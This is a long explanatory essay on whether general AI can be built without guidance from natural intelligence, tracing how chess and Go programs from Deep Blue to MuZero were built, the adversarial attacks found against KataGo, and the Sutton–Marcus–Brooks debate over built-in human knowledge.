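# Can general intelligence be built without guidance from natural intelligence? What chess and Go do and do not show

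## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes a human or animal mind. Most AI programs so far do one kind of thing well, such as playing chess or reading handwriting. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Researchers disagree about what a machine would need to start with to gain that ability. Human intelligence came from a very long history of biological evolution, and human culture has since added knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. Some researchers think a machine can do without all of this and learn by trial and error, while others think it must take over at least part of what evolution or culture has produced.

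The best-known evidence for starting from nothing comes from the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that was given the rules but no human games, began with random moves, and became far stronger than any human player. The most general AI systems of 2026, however, begin with human writing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, from sources including web pages, reference works, technical documentation and source code. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives a similar account of its Claude models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) had already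 reported that researchers were struggling to apply such self-taught systems to problems outside games.

These facts leave the question open. Go is a single game with fixed rules, and companies may train on human text because it is convenient rather than necessary.

### Why the starting point matters

Guidance matters mainly because a machine cannot try everything. When many independent choices combine, the number of possible cases grows until no computer can check them all, a problem called combinatorial explosion. Suppose a delivery robot must find its way through a building in which every junction offers three corridors. There are 3 routes across one junction, 9 across two and 27 across three. A computer that checks a million routes a second would take just under an hour to check all the routes across 20 junctions (3^20, about 3.5 billion). Across 40 junctions there are about 1.2 × 10^19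 routes, and the same computer would take about 385,000 years.

Now suppose someone who knows the building has put up a sign at every junction, ruling out one of the three corridors. The signs do not identify the right corridor, and 2^40 routes remain, or about 1.1 trillion, but the computer now finishes in 13 days.

Signs like these are guidance, which here means any information from natural intelligence that narrows what a machine has to search or learn. Real tasks are much larger than the building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the state space of Go, the set of all situations that can occur in the game, at about 10^170 legal positions, with roughly 250 possible moves at each turn. AlphaGo Zero examines only a tiny fraction of these positions, so a huge state space means that something has to narrow the search, but it does not by itself prove that a learner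 needs help from people.

Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, base their definition of intelligence on this point. They define it as the ability to acquire skills that narrow a search and steer it towards promising areas. Their example is a newborn child who has to learn to get to the airport. If she tries actions at random, she will almost certainly never arrive, because there are too many things she could do. If somebody teaches her to crawl, then to walk and to open doors, reaching the airport becomes feasible, even though the teacher never had airports in mind.

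### The basic terms

General intelligence comes in degrees. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the Legg-Hutter score as a reference point. This is a theoretical measure of a system's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight given to simpler tasks. They place human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They don't consider AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, general, because it is superhuman in only one domain. They judge that today's models already outperform humans in many respects but are not yet general enough.

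Natural intelligence is the intelligence of humans and other animals, together with the evolutionary process that produced it. The Conversation's *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence*, by a researcher who evolves digital brains, describes the brain as "cobbled together by Darwinian evolution" with no simple modular plan. Much human ability also comes from outside the brain. Genewein and colleagues point out that education and textbooks make people more capable, so the human level is not fixed. Because human writing holds some of this ability, a machine that learns from it is drawing on natural intelligence, even if its designers never studied neurons.

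A prior, or inductive bias, is what a learner assumes before it sees data, and it makes the learner favour some solutions over others. Every learner needs one, because a learner that assumed nothing would have no reason to prefer any guess about a case it had not yet met. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a universal learner, which no computer can run and which Genewein and colleagues treat as the upper limit of machine intelligence. Even AIXI assumes that simpler explanations are more probable. A prior counts as guidance only when its content comes from brains, evolution or people, and a general preference for simplicity is at most a borderline case.

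The two sides of the opening contrast use different training methods. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. AlphaGo Zero used a form of it called self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text. Developers combine the two in practice. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on alignment, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

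### Six channels of guidance

A machine can get information from natural intelligence in several ways, and much of the disagreement about "learning from scratch" arises because people have different ones in mind.

Engineers can copy a design from brains. The usual example is convolution, in which a neural network moves one small filter across an image to detect the same feature anywhere in it. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this greatly reduces the number of values set in training, and that the brain appears to process visual input on similar principles. He is sceptical about how much such similarities explain, and attributes them to engineers' design decisions.

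They can also build in knowledge by hand, as a machine's counterpart to what an animal has at birth. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero. Its network's input had the shape of the 19 × 19 board, and its training used the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go position changes nothing that matters. Earlier Go programs had more built-in knowledge. According to the same list, all of them ruled out moves that fill in a player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn that such moves are usually bad.

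Human-made data consists of what people wrote, drew, filmed or played, mostly for their own purposes. The original AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in games by human experts, and GPT-6 Astra learned from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among many other sources. Synthetic data blurs the boundary of this channel, because OpenAI also trained Astra on data generated by earlier models such as GPT-5.5, which had themselves learned from human text. Some of the human guidance therefore reached Astra indirectly. Silver and colleagues warn that expert data can also limit what a system achieves, and Genewein and colleagues discuss an "Abstraction Barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot discover new ones from raw data.

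Human feedback and teaching differ from ordinary data because people produce them for the learner's benefit. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work for Astra. After pretraining, Anthropic trains its models further to align their behaviour with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The order of lessons also counts, as when a child learns to walk before she has to find her way to an airport.

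The choice of algorithm is easier to overlook, because it does not appear in the data. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero without human games and without the lookahead search that AlphaGo Zero used throughout its training. QZero reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months on seven graphics processors. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, but it used far more hardware, so the difference in time cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone. Silver and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of design by training four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. Two design changes each added around 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A 600-point lead means winning roughly 97 games in 100. Every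 network learned from the same games, so the gain came from engineers' design decisions.

Finally, people supply goals, rules and simulators. AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go and used them to work out the position that any sequence of moves would produce. Its designers also set the reward (plus one for a win, minus one for a loss), a cut-off at 722 moves, and a scoring method that works even for unfinished games. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, needed less. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that MuZero learns a model of the rules during self-play and uses the real game only when it makes a move. Someone still had to provide a simulator that carries out the moves and determines the winner. The rules needed to build one for Go fit on a page or two, but there is no comparably short rulebook for general intelligence.

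"Without guidance" therefore makes a different claim for each channel, and AlphaGo Zero satisfies only some of them.

| Channel | What "without guidance" would mean | Did AlphaGo Zero do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designs copied from brains | A design that owes nothing to the study of nervous systems | Not entirely: its network is convolutional |
| Inborn knowledge built in by hand | No facts about the task at the start | Nearly: it had the board's shape and symmetries |
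| Human-made data | No text, pictures or games by people | Yes |
| Human feedback and teaching | Nobody who corrects the learner or orders its lessons | Yes |
| Engineers' choice of algorithm | A learning method that no person picked | No |
| Goals, rules and simulators | Aims and experience that no person arranged | No |

This explains how both sides can accept every row of the table and still disagree about whether the method relied on human guidance. Silver and colleagues wrote that it worked "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules", and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the result "truly learning from scratch". The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), he saw a hybrid that owed part of its success to prior human knowledge, and he pointed out that it could not cope with variations of the game without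 further training. Silver and colleagues had human games and Go expertise in mind, while Marcus also counted the knowledge that went into the design.

The strictest reading allows no human choices, which excludes every system ever built. Even when a machine makes a choice, a human has decided how it will choose. AlphaGo Zero's engineers let an automatic procedure tune its search settings, but they chose the procedure and told it what to optimise. Someone who simulates evolution on a computer must still write the rules by which the simulated creatures live and reproduce. Since no experiment could meet this standard, evidence can settle only narrower disagreements: whether a system needs brain-like designs, built-in knowledge, human data or teaching, and how much a goal or simulator may contain before it gives away the answer.

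### Three senses of "beating evolution"

Claims that machines have beaten evolution, or soon will, are ambiguous in a similar way.

A machine may outperform evolved brains at tasks that evolution never selected for, such as chess and Go. Our ancestors did not depend on these games for survival, and human players have to use mental abilities that evolved for other purposes.

Outperforming brains at something evolution did select for, such as recognising or handling objects, is a different problem. Čevora illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could choose world-class moves, but a human helper had to move the pieces. The rules of chess fit on one sheet of paper, whereas nobody has managed to write down rules for recognising a chess piece of any style, from any angle and in any light. The example shows that these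 tasks are hard to specify, but not that machines can never do them, because computers have since learned to recognise objects by training on millions of pictures.

The phrase can also mean that a machine's search process is faster than natural selection. Go can't test this, because natural selection never selected for skill at Go. The closest comparison is with human culture, which, according to Silver and colleagues, built up its knowledge of the game from millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero's first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. It took far less time than human culture did, but it is not clear that it needed fewer games. The comparison with natural selection does apply to general intelligence, because evolution produced human intelligence. The evolutionary argument starts from that fact and concludes that engineers should be able to produce what a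 blind process produced.

### The three positions

Some researchers think general methods of search and learning can reach general intelligence with enough computing power, without any knowledge taken from brains or people. Others think biology must supply guidance, because machines lack the knowledge about learning that genomes have accumulated over millions of years of evolution. Still others think human-made data provides the guidance, because text and other records contain much of the knowledge that evolution and culture produced.

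Someone who thinks AI needs guidance from biology need not choose the most obvious channel for it. The neuroscientist Danko Nikolić firmly defends the need for biology, yet he does not propose copying the brain's wiring. In *To create a strong AI, we'll have to create a gigantic AI-kindergarten* (2015), he argues that human behaviour already reflects what the genome stores, so people should pass this knowledge on by teaching machines much as they teach small children.

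## How machines mastered chess and Go, and what help they had

Board games are the easiest place to check how much help a machine needed from people, because the engineers published detailed accounts of what they built into each system. Five programs mark the main steps. IBM's Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that people wrote by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero then each did without something the previous program had needed.

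### How large the games are

The size of a game can mean the number of positions that could arise on the board or the number of different games that two players could play. For chess, Bratko (2018), in *AlphaZero*, cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1950 estimates of more than 10^40 positions and more than 10^120 games. Shannon reasoned that one move by White and one reply by Black can go about 1,000 ways, and that a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which gives about 1,000^40, or 10^120, games.

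Go is a larger game than chess. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Only about one in a hundred is legal, because the rules remove any group of stones that has no empty point beside it. This leaves about 10^170 positions, the figure Le Roux (2017) reports in *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter*. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* gives the number of possible complete games as 10^360 for Go and 10^120 for chess. The Go figure is roughly what 250 choices at each of 150 turns would produce.

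Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions per second. At that speed, it would have needed more than 10^24 years to look at 10^40 positions once. A program can save work by ignoring most of the available moves and by judging a position without playing the game to the end. Both require some judgement about which moves and positions are good, and the five programs got that judgement from different sources.

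### Deep Blue: judgement written by hand

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the parts of Stockfish, a champion chess program of 2016, and notes that Deep Blue had a very similar architecture, though important details differed. Such a program describes a position by features that chess experts chose, such as the pieces left on each side, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If an extra knight added 3 points and an exposed king subtracted 1, a player with both would score 2.

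The program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best move available. A method called alpha-beta pruning lets it skip much of this search. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It then considers another move and finds that the opponent could reply by capturing its queen and losing nothing in return. It can reject that move without checking the opponent's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first.

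Such cuts are safe in any two-player game of this type, but chess programs also make riskier cuts that depend on knowledge of chess. For example, they skip a line of play when even the largest plausible capture would not rescue it. They also use an opening book, which lists good first moves, and tables that give perfect play when only a few pieces remain. Deep Blue combined this sort of knowledge with very fast hardware. It lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the return match in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5.

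### AlphaGo: judgement learned from people

The same method failed in Go because nobody could write a good scoring formula. Go players talk about "light" and "heavy" shapes of stones, and *Scientific American* says these concepts are much harder to program than the rules. Monte Carlo tree search, a partial solution from 2006, samples promising lines of play instead of trying every move. *Learning to Play* says this upset researchers who had been taught that a program must check all moves, since a harmless-looking move may lead to a strong attack. The technique made Go programs much stronger, but they still could not beat the champions.

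AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. A policy network proposed moves, so the program could ignore most of the others, and a value network estimated who would win, so the program didn't have to search to the end of the game. Looking five moves ahead with 250 choices at each move means examining about a trillion lines of play. Considering only five candidates at each move reduces that to 3,125.

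People supplied the first version of this judgement. DeepMind trained the policy network on the expert moves until it could predict the human choice 57 percent of the time, against a previous record of 44 percent (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). The network then improved by playing against itself, and became strong enough to defeat the best earlier Go programs without any search. DeepMind trained the value network on another 30 million positions, this time from the program's own games. AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other programs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March.

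### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: judgement learned from search

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. It combined AlphaGo's two networks into one, which takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. These outputs are useless at first. They improve because the tree search turns a poor guess into a slightly better one, which the network then learns from.

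Before each move, the program runs a series of simulations through a tree of possible continuations. At every branch it has to decide which move to examine next. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule that MuZero uses, which closely follows AlphaZero's. For small searches it comes to choosing the move with the highest value of

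Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has found after the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose 100 simulations have gone as follows.

| Move | Q | P | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.39 | 20 | 0.73 |
| C | 0 (not yet tried) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 |

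The next simulation goes to move B. Move A looks better so far, but B has been searched less, and the formula adds a bonus for that. Move C comes later because the network gave it a low rating. As the search continues, most simulations go to the moves that keep leading to good positions, and the program plays one of these.

The game continues in this way to the end, and the finished game becomes training material. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 percent but the search spent 60 percent of its simulations on it, training pushes the network towards 60 percent. The final result corrects the estimates of who was winning. In symbols, training reduces

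(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large network weights. The result of the game is z and the network's forecast is v. The network's move probabilities are p, and π is the share of simulations that each move received. The better network makes the next search more accurate, which produces better training material, and the cycle repeats. The only outside check is the rules' verdict on who won.

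After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson soon drew opposite lessons from the result in the debate about general AI.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, which tested how general it was. Go suits a convolutional network unusually well because its rules are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points. Chess is a less natural fit, since pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Rotated and mirrored positions are not equivalent in chess, so DeepMind stopped treating them as equivalent. It used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

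AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been choosing them far better. Bratko warns against calling this a human style of play, since people examine only a few positions per second.

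AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but Bratko estimates that it needed about 6.9 million games to reach the level of the best human players. That is close to the number in a standard database of serious human chess, which covers the game's whole recorded history and contained 7.1 million games in 2018. Bratko notes that the comparison is crude because no human champion has learned from all the games in the database. AlphaZero also arrived at some of the same knowledge as human players, finding and often playing all twelve of the most popular human openings during training.

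### MuZero: learning the rules it plans with

MuZero looks ahead using its learned model instead of the exact rules. One part of its network converts the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and any reward. A third predicts good moves and the likely result. The search runs entirely on these hidden states.

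During training, the program takes a stretch of a real game, runs its model five steps forward, and adjusts the network so that its predictions agree with the search's choices, the rewards and the final result. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble a Go board, and it can leave out anything that doesn't affect these predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Its model of Go remained reliable when Schrittwieser and colleagues had it search for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. The same algorithm played 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best method in 42 of them. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, presumably because the learned models were less accurate. A learned model can therefore substitute for the rules in Go, but it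 may be a weaker substitute where the world is harder to predict.

### How little of Go the programs saw

It is possible to estimate how much of Go such a program ever visits. Take AlphaZero's training at Go, which was larger than AlphaGo Zero's first run. It consisted of 21 million games with 800 simulations per move, and each simulation adds at most one new position to the search. Assume generously that every game lasted 722 moves, the cut-off that DeepMind set for AlphaGo Zero, and that no position ever came up twice:

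21,000,000 × 722 × 800 ≈ 1.2 × 10^13 positions

Dividing by 10^170 gives a share of about 10^-157. If DeepMind had repeated this 34-hour training run nonstop for the age of the universe, the total would have reached about 4 × 10^25 positions, still less than one part in 10^144. AlphaGo Zero's first run had fewer than a quarter as many games, but the difference is negligible at this scale.

Such a small share was enough partly because most legal positions are irrelevant. They look like stones scattered at random, and two players trying to win will almost never reach them. Each training example also changes weights that the network uses for all positions, and because the network is convolutional, what it learns about a pattern in one corner carries over to the others. Finally, the program runs a new search from each position it faces, so the network's initial estimate only has to be good enough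 to point the search in a useful direction.

The programs did need many games, which were easy to generate. Bratko notes that the rules of chess and Go are simple and known, which allows almost unlimited experiments, whereas data in medicine or biology may be slow and expensive to collect. A network trained on as little of Go as the estimate suggests can be relied on only in positions similar to those it trained on. Its average results against ordinary opponents will not show where it becomes unreliable.

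### What people supplied

Sorted by the six channels of guidance, the help that each program had looks like this.

| Channel | Deep Blue | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs copied from brains | None | Convolution | Convolution | Convolution | Convolution |
| Inborn knowledge built in by hand | Chess features, weights, rules for skipping moves | Hand-made Go features | Board shape and symmetries | Board shape, coding of moves, typical number of legal moves | Board shape, how many past positions matter |
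| Human-made data | Opening book | 30 million expert positions | None | None | None |
| Human feedback and teaching | Experts refined the scoring | None in training | None | None | None |
| Engineers' choice of algorithm | Alpha-beta search | Imitation, self-play, tree search | Self-play, tree search | Self-play, tree search | Self-play, tree search on a learned model |
| Goals, rules and simulators | Exact rules | Exact rules | Exact rules | Exact rules | A working game, the legal moves in the current position, the result |

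AlphaGo's successors used no human data and less hand-built knowledge. They kept nearly the same network design and general search method, which were the basis of Gary Marcus's objection.

*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats the abilities of any person or machine as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing a situation, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have only experience and some minimal algorithm, such as one that adjusts weights after a reward. AlphaZero had much more. Programmers wrote its tree search, chose convolution, gave it the rules, and laid out its inputs to fit the board. People who knew both games presumably also decided to use Go's symmetries in AlphaGo Zero and to drop them for chess.

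Marcus contrasts AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no rules, no tree search and no special representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. He suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and guesses that DeepMind had probably tried it. If it would have failed, AlphaZero owed part of its strength to the extra structure, and its success is evidence for "building in the right stuff to begin with".

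MuZero is evidence against part of this case, because it looked ahead without using the rules and played both Go and Atari with one algorithm. Marcus had expected that a program for both would need more built-in machinery than either of the earlier ones. MuZero did have more than the Atari program, since it included tree search, but it had less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. It still relied on some human knowledge. The real game supplied the legal moves in the current position, and DeepMind gave MuZero the last 100 positions in chess, compared with eight in Go, because whether a chess game is drawn can depend on what happened many moves earlier.

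Later work has weakened the case for other items on Marcus's list. He wrote that DeepMind had been unable to master complex board games without built-in trees, but Liu and Wang's QZero reached roughly AlphaGo's level without lookahead search in its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a Go program of professional strength that uses a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and does not rely on convolution. The rules, tree search and convolution have each proved dispensable, though no program has yet dropped all three.

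Marcus is still right on the general point that people chose every design. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, likewise told Le Roux that the insights that made it better came from humans. Marcus is also right that the results were narrow: AlphaZero could not even report which player had more stones on the board. But he admits that his positive proposal is weaker than his criticism, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many tasks.

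### A hole in superhuman Go

Attempts to make these programs lose have revealed a lot about what they learned. KataGo is a freely available Go program that learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, with a few extra features that people designed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

Their adversary started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, never against itself. While planning, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's move in any position, but it had no access to the network's internal workings. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

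The first adversary exploited a quirk in the scoring by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. This attack shows little about Go, and a simple rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically predicts with more than 99 percent confidence that it will win, sometimes until one move before the capture.

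| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 simulations | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million simulations | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million simulations | 72% of 50 games |

The adversary that exploits KataGo is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to this adversary, but the improvement is slow. At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it may need more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

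One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's method by studying its games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and he won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other people have used the method against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo. In separate work that Wang and colleagues cite, a similar attack won 65 percent of games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move.

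KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. This stopped the original adversary almost completely. After more training, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 simulations with a variation of the same trick. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a retrained adversary still beat the December 2023 network in 65 percent of games at 4,096 simulations and in 27 percent at 65,536.

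Researchers also trained the attacker and defender in turn over many rounds. *Beyond the Board* reports that this made KataGo more robust, but it also describes a new weakness that doesn't involve a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. Changing the network did not solve the problem either. The program with the vision transformer, which was just short of superhuman strength, lost to the original attack, so convolution cannot be the cause.

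Self-play is now the main suspected cause of KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side understands rings, neither will punish the other's mistakes, and the training games will do little to correct them. KataGo learned to judge very accurately the positions that arise between players like itself, but it did not learn a reliable general rule for when a group of stones is in danger. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that amateurs, by contrast, easily learn to recognise these shapes.

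This does not show that human examples would have prevented the failure. None of the defences tested that, and KataGo's hand-made features did not stop it from failing. Still, the most effective early remedy was a form of teaching, in which people noticed what the program was missing and added it to its training. But the program that found these flaws had also learned without human games. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaws.

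### Old skills and new ones

Chess and Go programs have outperformed human brains only at tasks those brains did not evolve to do. How machines compare at much older skills, such as seeing and moving, is a separate question.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but had great trouble matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, and we now do both so well that we hardly notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and may seem difficult mainly because we are not very good at it.

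By 2026, the part about seeing is much less true. Wang and colleagues note that image classifiers match or surpass people in several settings, although small, deliberate changes to a picture can still fool them. This progress fits Moravec's explanation better than it may seem, because the classifiers learned from huge collections of pictures made by people and did not have to work out from scratch what was worth seeing.

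Movement is harder for machines to master than board games, partly because they often cannot practise it as much. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. Bratko describes a tracked robot that had to practise in the real world because no simulator was accurate enough, and time and wear limited it to a small number of attempts. Faster processors do not remove that limit, which still applies in 2026 wherever engineers cannot simulate the task well enough. Moravec's observation therefore holds up better for handling an unfamiliar object in an untidy room than for recognising it.

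## The view that search, learning and computing power are enough

DeepMind's programs became stronger at chess and Go as the company removed human games and hand-built knowledge from them. Some researchers expect general intelligence to arrive in the same way. The best known are Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Their case rests on three premises:

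1. General methods that benefit from more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge.
2. Human knowledge helps a system at first and limits it later.
3. Reward and experience are enough, in principle, to produce general abilities.

Someone who accepts all three claims will conclude that engineers should build good methods of search and learning, provide computing power and something to learn from, and let the machine find the knowledge itself. The history of AI can provide evidence for or against the claims about general methods and human knowledge. The claim about reward concerns what is possible, and nobody has yet built a system that would confirm it.

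### The record of general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) takes his evidence from four fields. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how good players understand the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue won through massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that needed much more computation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or other features that researchers had chosen, but neural networks that learn their own features later did better.

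Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as though they will always have the same amount. With a fixed amount, human expertise is one of the few ways to improve a program. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he notes that computing power that doubles every 18 months grows a hundredfold in ten years. Suppose a team's expertise gives its program an advantage worth a hundred times more computing power, but the program then stops improving. A rival program without that expertise that improves with computing power will catch up in ten years. But in a three-year project, the rival's computing power will only quadruple, so the team with the expertise will win and will seem to have made the right choice.

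Faster computers would not have been enough without learning. In the building where every junction offers three corridors, a computer a hundred times faster can search only four junctions further in the same time. A program that learns which corridors to ignore in effect puts up its own signs, which save work at every later junction.

Sutton's four cases do not all support the same conclusion. Deep Blue's scoring formula came from chess experts, so its victory shows that massive search with fairly simple knowledge beat subtler approaches. The deep learning systems that now lead in speech and vision are evidence against having experts write in knowledge by hand, but they learned from huge collections of recordings and pictures that people had made. Go is the only case in which a machine reached the top without human examples or an expert's scoring formula.

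### Rodney Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days in the essay *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems still depended on human ingenuity, which had moved into the design of networks and the collection of data. One of his examples was convolution, a human design that saves image-recognition networks a great deal of computation. People had gathered and labelled the pictures these networks learned from. Brooks also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

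Sutton had already conceded part of this when he wrote in his essay that modern vision networks still use convolution. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that his lesson allows for "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation". This allowance is the best answer to Brooks on the design of networks. It distinguishes between designs that help a machine learn from whatever data it is given and designs that store what people already know about a task. Convolution mostly belongs to the first kind, since it works on photographs as well as Go boards. It is also replaceable, as the Go program with a vision transformer showed.

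The answer is weaker on data, where Sutton largely agrees with Brooks that current systems depend on people. He calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They made use of enormous computing power by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite, and he expects the reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. His former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, adds that synthetic data does not solve the problem because people still decide which data is worth generating. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, Javed would first have to find experts who knew what the training data should look like. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts. Brooks is therefore right about most current systems, but Sutton and Javed see the dependence on people as a fault that better methods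 can remove.

Also in 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed automating the work that Brooks had pointed to. His "AI-generating algorithms" would search for good network designs, good learning algorithms (machines have since discovered some learning rules), and environments to learn in. The environments would become harder as the learners improved, so nobody would have to plan the lessons. Clune based the idea on evolution on Earth, which produced human intelligence without an engineer. He expected the approach to need a great deal of computing power. His proposal answers Brooks more fully than Sutton's does because it also covers the environments the machine learns in, though people would still choose the overall search procedure.

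### When human knowledge becomes a limit

Sutton gives practical reasons why human knowledge eventually gets in the way. Researchers who are busy writing down what they know have less time for general methods, and they become attached to the approach they have worked on. The added knowledge also makes programs more complicated and less able to benefit from extra computing power. But he doesn't think knowledge and learning have to conflict. He told Sequoia Capital that "there's nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and he expects people to copy robots that have already learned rather than make each new one start from scratch.

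The AlphaGo Zero project provided the clearest evidence that imitating human experts helps a system early and limits it later. DeepMind trained one network through self-play and another of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitating network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting the experts' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This shows that imitation alone has a limit. Because the imitating network never went on to self-play, the experiment did not test whether starting from human games does lasting harm.

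Investors have drawn a stronger conclusion from AlphaGo Zero than the evidence allows. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces Sequoia Capital's investment in Silver's new company, Huang and Lin write that removing human games and relying on self-play raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But AlphaGo Zero also had a new network design, and DeepMind's own comparison of designs suggests that this could account for most of the gain.

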